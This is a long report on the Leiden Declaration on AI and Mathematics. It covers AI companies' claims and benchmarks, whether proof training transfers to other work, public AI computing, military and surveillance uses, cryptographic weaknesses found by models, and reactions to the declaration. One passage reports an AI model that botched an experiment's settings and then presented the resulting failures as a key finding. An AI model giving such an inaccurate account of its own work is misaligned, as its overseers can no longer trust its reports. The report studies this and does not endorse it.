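- They misleadingly present success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning.
- Governments should consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases or popular reports.

The working group did not claim that AI is bad at mathematics, though a headline about "AI capabilities" could easily leave that impression.

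### Companies about to sell shares

AI companies had an unusually strong incentive to impress investors in the week the declaration came out. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and Anthropic had both just moved closer to stock market listings, and AFP said OpenAI was probably not far behind. Michael Harris told the agency that the main companies were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract the investment they needed to survive.

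OpenAI had published its promotional video with Terence Tao the week before. Harris called Tao very generous but thought it "not healthy" to keep turning to one person as the voice of mathematics.

Harris was describing claims aimed at investors, but governments, which the declaration advises, read the same announcements. An announcement can mislead both audiences even if every number in it is correct. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, it reported a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Fortune (2026) reported that the benchmark's creator, the Arc Prize Foundation, had also measured 99.9%, but only with a particularly powerful set of tools around the model. With the benchmark's standard tools, the model scored 63%, which was still far better than any other publicly available model.

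### Why proofs are useful for training

Harris wrote in June that the industry had committed extraordinary resources to the idea that mechanizing proof is the key to reasoning in general. The idea attracts developers partly because they can train a model on formal proofs without needing a person to grade them, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof. The model writes many candidate proofs of a statement, a proof assistant accepts or rejects each one, and the developer adjusts the model to make it more likely to write proofs like the accepted ones.

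It is very important that the checker is reliable. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem 100 times and gets it right twice. A proof assistant would accept only those two proofs. A person or another AI system that wrongly accepts one bad proof in twenty would accept the two good proofs and about five of the 98 bad ones, so the model would mostly learn to write incorrect proofs that look convincing.

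Few other kinds of work have such a good checker. A programmer can run code against tests, and some scientific problems have a single numerical answer. But no program can reliably decide whether a research plan is worth carrying out. If models learn mainly from tasks with checkable answers, their skill should carry over best to other tasks with checkable answers.

The working group points out that companies assume the skill will carry over much further, but the declaration contains no evidence for or against this. Several groups have since published relevant tests.

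### From mathematics to physics

Theoretical physics is a good place to start because it relies on mathematics but has its own concepts and literature. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished research problems with definite answers. One problem requires simulating a fluid flowing over a flat plate and finding the typical width of the disturbances just above the surface. A world expert without AI could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. Each AI system attempted the whole set with no hints, once with web search and once without it.

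| AI system | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without | Cost with web search, at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 |

GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes, but the specialists rechecked and found subtle errors in their own solutions. The one problem it failed was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the other systems solved it either.

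Models scored lower on another physics benchmark. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on deriving published results and on working out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. Without outside tools, the models got between 19% and 74% of the changed problems right. Even with tools, they still made conceptual errors and left out arguments.

Low scores can also mislead policymakers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade leading physics benchmarks. They found that some of the evaluations were broken and that the best models had nearly reached the maximum score.

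These results show that models good at mathematics can also be very good at physics calculations, but they don't show that the models learned the physics from the mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved only three fewer problems without web search, and Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. To isolate the effect of theorem proving, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with formal proofs and one without, and compare them on other work.

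The closest thing to this is a small experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on physics problems generated by their own method. The model's accuracy on FrontierScience, a benchmark developed by OpenAI, rose from 61% to 72%. Training on one set of scientific problems therefore helped with another, but the training did not consist of proving theorems.

### From mathematics to ordinary work

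The research group Epoch AI ran a more demanding test, giving models its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The graders would have sent the work on every task back for revision if a person had submitted it.

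The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, but in one pilot experiment it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short even though they top the index that Epoch calculates from benchmark results, so a policymaker could not have learned this from the benchmark scores.

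Mathematics scores are also a poor guide to which model is best at other tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 points for mathematics on Epoch's index but 164 for software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. This fits poorly with the view that models become good at whatever a program can check, because developers can test code automatically too.

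The best evidence on the companies' side is that the same models tend to be strong in many fields. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch's index. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. These results probably reflect some general ability, but it's unclear from them how much of it came from training on mathematics.

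### How much of the warning survives

AI has solved several famous problems since June, including the Navier–Stokes problem. Chandra and colleagues add another, the "dying percolation conjecture", which AI agents have now proved. It concerns an infinite grid of pipes, each open with the same probability. Above some critical probability, water can spread infinitely far through the open pipes. The conjecture is that water cannot do so at exactly the critical probability.

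A minister who took AFP's headline as a reason to doubt AI's mathematical ability would have been badly wrong by the autumn. The working group's statement about commercial incentives is still true, but it justifies checking an announcement, not assuming it is false. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was correct even though the company had a strong incentive to exaggerate the result.

The warning about drawing conclusions from mathematics has held up better. In June, Portegies told Cursor that companies like to suggest that a model which can solve mathematical problems "can solve everything" and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive soon, which he called exaggerated. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the company's new model as the most intelligent in the world, citing its score of 98% on the hardest part of the benchmark FrontierMath and its help with long-unsolved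 problems. The newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived.

Whether Brockman was right depends partly on how AGI is defined. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines it as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. By this standard, he judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, with important gaps that are no longer simple errors.

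Portegies's objection now holds only in a narrower form. Success in mathematics is good evidence that a model can do other hard calculations with definite answers, but weak evidence about its judgment. Chandra and colleagues studied only what they call "turn-the-crank" problems, where a physicist adapts known techniques to a new case. In their experience, AI agents are not good at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier and equally interesting one, and agents asked to invent problems concentrate on details that physicists find dull. They say they cannot quantify these impressions, but note that agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

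The gap is also narrowing. In February 2026, an Epoch researcher tried to hand his job to AI, and it failed every task. By October, Epoch had dropped one chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. A government that plans around what AI cannot do would need to check its assumptions every few months.

### Which experts?

The advice to consult experts instead of press releases is sound for individual results. Mathematicians quickly corrected OpenAI's false claim about ten Erdős problems in 2025, and just as quickly confirmed its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in 2026. In both cases, they gave a more accurate account than most newspapers could have.

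Experts have been less reliable at predicting progress. Gowers wrote in May that "we are all having to keep revising upwards" our view of what language models can do in mathematics. Mathematicians also have no special knowledge of how well a model can run an experiment or design a chart, so a government would learn more about general reasoning from the people who test models on such work. The working group allows for this by recommending "experts, including mathematicians".

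By September, some mathematicians were giving a very different warning. *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026) is an open letter from 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, to its president, Paul Nurse. They expressed "extreme concern", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026).

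The letter and the declaration are compatible, since companies can exaggerate the abilities of a technology that is improving alarmingly fast. But the slogan "Don't believe the hype" encourages people to expect less of AI, and the letter to expect more.

### Regulation

No government appears to have answered the declaration by early December 2026. On regulation, the working group calls for "significantly increased public oversight" of the technology industry, citing military and mass surveillance programmes, technologies that spread misinformation and undermine democracy, and environmental costs as examples of its concerns. This would be hard for a government to answer, because the working group does not propose a law or a regulator, or say which systems the oversight should cover.

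None of the examples has much to do with mathematics, and the working group presents itself as supporting a demand that others have already made. This was probably the most that sixteen people with very different views of AI could agree on. The advice is so general that a government could pass almost any AI law and claim to have followed it, while a government that passed no law would not have rejected any specific proposal.

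The list also omits the speed of development, which worried the Fellows of the Royal Society. Rules on surveillance or energy use would not necessarily slow the companies down.

### A CERN for AI-assisted science

The working group is more practical about public computing. It wants governments to pay for alternatives to proprietary technology, from basic services for online collaboration to computer clusters for mathematical modelling and machine learning, but it does not ask for a public rival to ChatGPT.

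In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026), a mathematician at the Université de Montréal, proposes publicly funded AI systems as capable as the best commercial ones. His model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries finance together. Researchers would get free basic access and could apply for more computing power for large projects, much as astronomers apply for telescope time.

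He gives several reasons not to depend on private companies. Some research uses confidential or classified data, and unpublished ideas also need protection. He argues that after the Navier–Stokes dispute, the mere possibility that a company's models could learn from a researcher's drafts is enough to destroy trust. A public service could promise never to train on drafts. A university could seek the same promise from a company by contract, but it would be harder to check.

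His example of harm to young researchers is less convincing. Julia Stadlmann worked for two years on the first improvement in more than a decade to the record for bounded gaps between primes, and AI-assisted efforts beat her result within days. Public AI would have given her better tools, but everyone else would have had them too, so somebody might have overtaken her just as fast.

The main difficulty is money. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, estimates that a public effort of this kind would cost more than $100 billion over time, which is about ten times the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation. Koukoulopoulos points to existing public programmes in Canada and the European Union, and EBRAINS's *RAISE and Beyond* gives the budget of the one closest to his idea:

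| Programme | Public money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE pilot (EU) | €107 million | A "virtual" institute that pools computing, data, talent and funding for AI in science |
| Sovereign computing strategy (Canada) | C$2 billion over five years | Computing for AI, with up to half for public supercomputers |
| AI gigafactories (EU) | Up to €10 billion | Up to seven very large computing centres |

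The EU expects the gigafactories to attract at least €20 billion more. Even then, they would cost only about a third of Baldi's estimate, and they are not mainly for scientists. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* questions whether enough European start-ups want to develop their own large models, and warns that the EU could end up subsidising the companies it wants to depend on less.

A public service could avoid most of the cost by running models that anyone can download. But the two downloadable models in the physics test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved only 27 and 21 of the 50 problems with web search, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49. Commercial access to GPT-6 Astra cost less than $3 per problem, so a university might do better to buy subscriptions for everyday calculations. A public system would matter more for work on the scale of the Navier–Stokes proof, which cost OpenAI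 millions of dollars.

The comparison with CERN is also imperfect. Governments built CERN together because no company was going to provide the particle collisions physicists needed. But companies already sell access to powerful AI, and a public laboratory would have to compete with them for staff and computer chips. The working group mentions the "lucrative jobs" that industry has offered mathematicians at a time when universities are short of money.

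Before the declaration, governments were already doing some of what the working group asked for, for their own reasons. The European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a public AI facility for academic research in April 2024, and the EU launched the RAISE pilot in 2025. According to interface, a think tank, the EU was by then also expanding its network of publicly funded "AI factories", most of them based on supercomputers, from thirteen sites to nineteen.

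Critics reply that these programmes use CERN's name but lack its independence. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* cites a confederation of European AI researchers' list of what made CERN successful. CERN was founded by an international treaty, takes only public money and answers to no single government, company or EU institution. Each member country sends one scientific and one political delegate to CERN's governing council.

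The Centre for Future Generations, another think tank, has designed an AI laboratory that would leave ultimate control with its member countries, which could include Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would be a joint undertaking, the legal form the EU already uses to run its shared supercomputers. This would probably be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation, but the Commission normally takes part in joint undertakings, so the laboratory would be less independent than CERN.

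CERN has begun to build its own AI. Nikhef's *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie* announced in October 2026 that CERN would develop models with the French company Mistral. In November, *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics* (Duncombe, 2026) described a "high-risk, high-gain" plan for a model that could be as large and flexible as a language model but would learn from physical data.

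## Military and surveillance uses of mathematics

CERN's founding convention states that the laboratory shall have "no concern with work for military requirements". Many German universities have adopted similar voluntary rules, known as civil clauses, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025). Under a civil clause, the institution decides which work its researchers will refuse, whereas the declaration's working group leaves that decision to each mathematician.

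The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* asks mathematicians to evaluate the ethical consequences of their research as best they can and to withdraw from harmful work if necessary. It also says that they should accept only external partnerships that respect the declaration's values, and that collaborations with industry should leave contributors free to speak about company policy.

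The condition on partnerships does little to exclude military work. The five numbered values concern proof, credit, transparency, evaluation and independent research, and a weapons laboratory that published its proofs and cited its sources could respect all of them. The only ground for refusing such a laboratory is a sentence after the list about the duty "to care for other people and our environment". The working group doesn't recommend civil clauses to universities either. It advises funders to consider the declaration's values in joint projects with industry, but this advice doesn't cover grants from defence ministries.

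### The argument for complicity

Jim Portegies told Cursor that many mathematicians suddenly face ethical questions because their work can improve AI models that other people then use for war or mass surveillance. The working group's version of this argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train general-purpose models on mathematical papers and formal libraries.
2. Companies sell some of these models for military and surveillance purposes.
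3. People who knowingly contribute to something harmful, and do nothing about it, share responsibility for it.
4. Mathematicians who fail to act therefore risk becoming complicit.

The third step is implicit in the declaration, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The working group also concedes that many mathematicians never expected their work to be used in such systems, so it doesn't blame them for papers they have already published.

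Developers train models on mathematics partly because software can check formal proofs without human help. It is much harder to say how much this training matters to an army, because companies publish little about their training data and research on whether mathematics improves a model's other abilities is mixed. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reported that mathematical training improved a model's results on two general benchmarks, but *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that gains in mathematics often fail to transfer to other tasks. A model that summarises intelligence reports might be nearly as good without mathematical training.

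The argument is stronger for formal libraries, because relatively few people write them and each person contributes a larger share. Commelin and colleagues wanted licences that protect these libraries from unrestricted commercial use without attribution. Mathlib's current licence lets anyone use it for any purpose, including military ones. Its contributors could try to exclude military use from future versions, but Mathlib would then no longer meet the standard definition of open-source software, which doesn't allow restrictions on fields of use.

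### The Pentagon and the AI companies

Companies sell these models to the military. In June and July 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which is based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain, describes an intimate relationship between the four companies and the military. The article came out on 8 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

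The companies accept different uses. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), Anthropic was willing to help the United States fight wars, but not to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic's contract collapsed. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

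The courts have disagreed about whether Hegseth could do this. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

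The dispute complicates the argument for complicity, because a company that sells a model to an army does not necessarily allow every use of it. But mathematicians whose papers helped to train the model have no say in which uses the company allows, or in which companies train on their papers. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was already deploying other advanced models tuned for military use. Any widely available paper has probably helped to train those models too.

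The appeal ruling may also make it harder to find out what the models are used for. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. The working group wants employees and contributors to be free to criticise a company's policies, but this would not help if the company were afraid to criticise the government. Without public disputes like Anthropic's, mathematicians would have less information to evaluate the consequences of their work.

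### Defence money for pure mathematics

Mathematicians can also work for the military without going through an AI company. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, runs a programme called Exponentiating Mathematics, or expMath. It aims to build an AI "co-author" that breaks a hard problem into lemmas (smaller statements that together prove the theorem) and proves them. Some teams build such systems, and others test them on professional-level mathematics.

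DARPA's *Math + AI = Tomorrow's breakthroughs* (2025) lists national security and continued American leadership in technology among the reasons for the programme, and cryptography and fluid dynamics among the fields that could benefit. When asked whether it was interested in effects beyond mathematics, DARPA (2025) replied, "This program focuses on pure math." DARPA is paying for pure mathematics because it expects the results to be useful elsewhere, so the two statements are compatible.

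In March 2026, DARPA selected 13 university-based teams. The University of Maryland and MIT received $2.6 million for their project, according to Maryland Today's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI*. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, received $5 million for a system that will draw on existing formal libraries for the proof assistants Lean and Isabelle, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math Advancement*. People who wrote those libraries are therefore contributing to a defence-funded project, whether or not they approve of it. This use of their work is better documented than anything about the training of commercial models.

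The start-ups Axiom, Harmonic and Math Inc. gave presentations at the programme's opening event, according to DARPA's *expMath* page. The page doesn't list them as recipients of funding.

A mathematician could reasonably join expMath and still sign the declaration. An AI co-author for pure mathematics would be useful to people with no connection to the military, and the US armed forces have funded pure mathematics since the 1940s without controlling most of the results. But a mathematician who thinks AI is making mathematics more useful in war has a reason to refuse to join, even if nothing in the project is secret.

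### Weaknesses in cryptography

In cryptography, a mathematical discovery can directly affect security. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easy, but finding the two factors of 8,051 takes some searching. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can immediately factor it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Real systems use numbers far too large to factor by searching, so their security depends on nobody finding a good enough shortcut.

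On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics but did not name an algorithm, so factoring is only an illustration here. They see no immediate threat to the public. The US government's new "post-quantum" standards rely on different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses, and both companies plan to switch their own systems to them by the middle of 2027.

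The companies told the government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The official warnings were still confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December, three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), described "a significant threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

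The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Two parts of the declaration conflict on whether they should. The working group wants mathematical results published in peer-reviewed venues, where others can verify them, and makes no exception for dangerous ones. But publishing an attack before people have replaced the vulnerable systems could cause great harm, so an author who followed the advice to evaluate ethical consequences would keep the attack secret for a while. The ethical advice should take priority here, because the delay can end once enough people have replaced those systems.

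Secrecy protects the public from criminals, but it also prevents outside experts from checking how serious the weaknesses are, and it could help with surveillance. The NSA, which protects American systems, also intercepts foreign communications. If the agency has learned enough about the weaknesses, it could exploit them against anyone who has not yet switched. Nothing in the joint statement suggests that it has done so.

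The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument for testing cryptography because a safer replacement already exists, but it would be a poor one for developing a weapon against which there is no defence.

Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography. The models may refuse some questions from number theorists, since the same techniques can be used for both pure research and attacks. The working group worried that commercial interests would restrict access to mathematical tools, but this restriction has a public-interest justification.

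### Earlier refusals

Scientists were debating when to refuse work long before AI. In *The Uppsala Code of Ethics for Scientists*, Gustafsson, Rydén and colleagues (1984) presented a code asking scientists to refrain from research they considered unethical. Its preamble, which Fawcett (1994) reprints in *The ethics of science and scholarship*, expresses doubt that scientists can ethically support weapons development at all, a stronger position than the Leiden group takes.

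The Uppsala Code also asks the scientific community to support colleagues who stop their research for ethical reasons. The declaration makes no such request, although it raises concerns about precarious academic jobs. A doctoral student risks more than a professor by giving up defence-funded work, because the student may lose a career rather than only a grant.

Mathematicians have sometimes tried to refuse such work collectively. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the NSA's surveillance in 2013, Alexander Beilinson of the University of Chicago urged the American Mathematical Society to cut ties with the agency. In 2014, Tom Leinster of the University of Edinburgh questioned whether mathematicians should cooperate with GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. Their letters and articles started a debate in both countries, but the American Mathematical Society kept its ties with the NSA,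 and GCHQ continued to fund mathematicians through the Heilbronn Institute in Bristol.

The campaign against predictive policing attracted more support. Predictive policing software uses past records to predict where crimes will happen. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they record more crime there, and the software may then send them back, even if crime is just as common elsewhere. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, *Boycott collaboration with police* (Aougab, Ardila and colleagues, 2020) called on mathematicians to stop working with police departments. It had ten authors, and more than 1,500 other researchers joined them, according to Haverford College.

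Predictive policing declined afterwards. NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by American defence lawyers, lists bans in Santa Cruz in 2020 and Oakland in 2021. The best-known supplier, PredPol, later renamed itself Geolitica and shut down.

The mathematicians probably did not cause much of this. KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?* reports that Santa Cruz's police had already stopped using the software in 2017, under a new chief. The software also seems to have predicted crimes poorly. The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) reports that officials in Plainfield said they had never used Geolitica's predictions to direct patrols. The boycott may have added to the pressure on cities, but the timing in Santa Cruz suggests that police had their own reasons to stop using the software.

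### Three objections to withdrawing

The most common objection is that a theorem is too remote from a weapon for its author to be responsible. This objection is convincing for much of pure mathematics. Fluid dynamics is important in missile design, but the Navier–Stokes proofs describe a flow that no real fluid can produce, so engineers have no obvious use for them. The Uppsala group accepted that scientists sometimes can't assess the consequences of their work, and the Leiden group asks only that they make an honest attempt.

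Mathematics that seems to have no military use can later acquire one. In 1940, the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory or was likely to for many years. Number theory is now central to cryptography. *Let's Take Responsibility For Our Math* (2020), a post on AMS Blogs, argues that even abstract mathematicians are partly responsible for how others use their work.

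A sensible standard would depend on what a person can foresee and change. Someone who designs a policing algorithm can foresee its use and refuse to build it. A person who posts a paper on prime numbers can foresee that it will help train AI models, but can't control which ones or what they do. If that person shares any responsibility, it is mainly a reason to press companies and governments for better rules rather than to stop proving theorems.

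Another objection is that one person's withdrawal changes little, because somebody else will do the work. The Pentagon's response to Anthropic supports this, since even a leading AI company was replaceable within months. Mathematicians also can't withdraw their published papers from models already trained on them, and can only refuse future jobs, contracts and grants.

Just Mathematics Collective's *Towards a Mathematics Beyond Police and Prisons* (2020) replies that a boycott can be useful even if most participants have no direct leverage. Most signatories of the police letter were presumably never going to work with the police, but by signing they expressed disapproval and made such work less respectable among their colleagues. This is plausible, but norms change slowly, and AI could weaken their effect. If a model can find a flaw in an encryption system, an intelligence agency needs fewer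 mathematicians and has less reason to care how many refuse.

Another objection is that defence and policing can be legitimate, and that experts do more good by taking part. Replying to the police boycott, Ingrid Daubechies, Ezra Miller and Cynthia Rudin wrote that "withdrawal is not the solution" and argued that it was irresponsible to abandon efforts to fix software that turned out to promote racist outcomes. The collective answered that even a perfectly unbiased algorithm would help an institution it considers oppressive, and its members called this a political position. Better mathematics could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about the police.

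A mathematician whose country is under attack may conclude that caring for other people requires helping to defend them. The declaration allows this because it tells mathematicians to withdraw from "harmful" work, not from all military work. The participants in October's Harvard summit went further toward cooperation. Harvard CMSA recommends sustained partnerships between universities, industry and government agencies, and does not exclude defence agencies. Mathematicians would guide these partnerships, which are meant to advance discovery, human understanding and AI safety.

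A civil clause would spare individuals some of these decisions, but not all of them. CERN's convention bars it from military work, yet it plans to develop AI models with Mistral, which announced a partnership with the German defence company Helsing in 2025. The convention clearly rules out building a weapon at CERN, but it is less clear whether CERN's physicists should mind if their work also improves models that Mistral sells to an army.

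## Who signed, who objected and what followed

The working group cannot make anyone refuse military work or follow its other advice. Its influence depends on how many people and organisations support the declaration and whether any of them turn the recommendations into rules.

### From 130 signatures to more than 4,400

More than 130 people had signed by the time the declaration came out on 2 June, according to Gizmodo, and early headlines gave the number as over 150 mathematicians. By 10 June the total was about 1,500, as working group member Karthik Ganapathy reported in *Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics*, a message asking colleagues to add their names. Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* (2026) reported more than 2,300 later that month. Gowers wrote on 26 July that over 3,000 people had signed, and the declaration's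 website showed 4,445 names on 24 November.

According to the more reliable figures, about two-thirds of the Leiden Declaration's signatures came in the first eight weeks. One stored copy of its *Signatories* page, dated 23 July, lists 4,443 names, but that date is almost certainly wrong, since it would mean that only two people signed in the following four months.

The Fields Medallists' letter of September collected more signatures in a week than the declaration did in nearly six months. The Medallists were better known than the declaration's sixteen authors and published when many mathematicians were angry about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. They also asked less of signatories, who had only to agree with a diagnosis rather than publicly support the declaration's twenty-three recommendations on subjects from citations to warfare.

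Only individuals can sign the Leiden Declaration. Organisations' endorsements appear separately and don't count towards the total, according to the declaration's *About this website* page. The 24 most recent names on the homepage in late November included doctoral students, postdocs and professors from four continents, the president of the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, and an associate professor at a Japanese medical school. An earlier signatory listed a software company as his affiliation. The signatories are therefore mostly academics, but not all are mathematicians, contrary to what some headlines implied.

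More people signed the declaration than attended the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's main gathering. This is good evidence that worry about AI extends well beyond the people who went to Leiden.

The list of signatories doesn't show what share of mathematicians agree with the declaration. Most of the world's tens of thousands of research mathematicians have not signed. Some disagree, some dislike petitions, and others have probably never read the text. The total also doesn't show which recommendations signatories care about, because someone who signed for better citations counts the same as someone who signed out of concern about mass surveillance. Surveying a random sample of mathematicians on each recommendation would show both.

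When signing the declaration, Manan Jain of the Indian Institute of Science Education and Research in Mohali commented on its site that mathematicians in the global south already lack opportunities and resources. Jain expects AI from profit-driven companies to widen the gap.

### Endorsements, and one refusal

The IMU endorsed the declaration on the day it came out. Sorger announced the endorsement in a circular to the member organisations. He invited them to read his editorial but did not ask them to adopt the recommendations.

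The Executive Committee and the Committee on Publishing had followed the drafting closely. In the editorial of an IMU newsletter (2026), Sorger singled out two dangers. Unequal access to tools and computing could create new inequalities between countries, between institutions and even within departments. Some areas of mathematics could also become fashionable merely because AI works well in them. He was more relaxed about industry than the working group was, and thought it unrealistic to expect every useful partnership with a company to meet academic standards of openness.

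Sorger didn't expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. The IMU's General Assembly met in New York on 20 and 21 July, and its 157 delegates from 66 countries could have expressed a view on the declaration. None of the fifteen resolutions they passed mentions it or AI (IMU, 2026). Most dealt with thanks, statutes and money, but in one the delegates called for unimpeded contact between mathematicians in different countries, so they were willing to take a position on professional matters. The endorsement therefore expresses the view of the IMU's leaders and did not result from a vote by the world's mathematical societies.

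*Nature* published an editorial on 18 June stating that it "wholeheartedly endorses both the declaration process and its conclusions", according to the Leiden Declaration's *News* page. The editorial praised the declaration for protecting human judgement, transparency and fairness, as quoted in Leiden University's *Leiden is gaining a reputation for hosting meetings on integrity in science* (2026). It also noted that the supporters included deep sceptics of AI and optimists. *Nature* wants other disciplines to follow the mathematicians' example. Its support matters to scientists outside mathematics, though as a journal *Nature* has an obvious interest in a declaration that demands publication in journals.

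| Organisation | Position | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Union | Endorsed the declaration | 2 June |
| London Mathematical Society | Published a summary | 2 June |
| Edinburgh Mathematical Society | Welcomed it | June |
| *Nature* | Endorsed it in an editorial | 18 June |
| Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics | Endorsed it | 24 July |
| European Mathematical Society | Decided not to endorse it | 5 August |
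| Mathlib Initiative | Endorsed it | September |
| Royal Dutch Mathematical Society | Endorsed it | By 24 November |

The organisers also list support from the Mexican, Turkish and Norwegian mathematical societies and from Hungary's Rényi Institute. They do not list the American Mathematical Society as an endorser, although its former president Bryna Kra helped write the text and its *Notices* published an article about it.

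The Executive Committee of the European Mathematical Society decided not to formally endorse the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* because views differed widely among mathematicians and within the committee, and because AI's long-term effects were still emerging. The committee called the text a valuable contribution but thought the discussion needed more attention to the opportunities AI may create.

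The Edinburgh Mathematical Society, the principal mathematical society in Scotland, has the same initials as the European Mathematical Society. Readers could therefore mistake its notice that "the EMS welcomes" the declaration for approval by the European body.

The European committee's complaint about balance has some basis. The preamble mentions enthusiasm for new discoveries, but the lists that follow contain five threats and no opportunities. But a declaration about risks doesn't need to be balanced, and its recommendations don't depend on a gloomy forecast. Even a mathematician who expects AI to be wonderful for the subject benefits when authors disclose the tools they used.

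The Mathlib Initiative also supported the declaration, calling it a wake-up call and a starting point for discussion. The initiative's director, Johan Commelin, co-organised the Leiden workshop, and AI developers rely heavily on Mathlib. Its support suggests that people who build tools for automated mathematics did not read the declaration as an attack on their work.

Robbert Dijkgraaf told Leiden University that mathematicians needed clear guidelines to protect the deeper purpose of their subject, which he described as "the cultivation of understanding, judgement and human insight". HUN-REN's *Researchers Unite to Promote Responsible Use of AI* names Terence Tao among the declaration's supporters.

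### Rules, a warning or a cry for help

Journalists emphasized different parts of the eleven-page declaration. AFP's report led with the advice to governments, and sites such as Phys.org used "don't believe the hype" in their headlines. Scientific American wrote that researchers had "proposed rules" to prevent AI from overpowering humans in mathematics. Gizmodo wrote that mathematicians were "setting some boundaries", but added in its subheading that it was fine for AI to reshape the subject. The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* described a demand that AI companies stop using mathematicians' work without permission.

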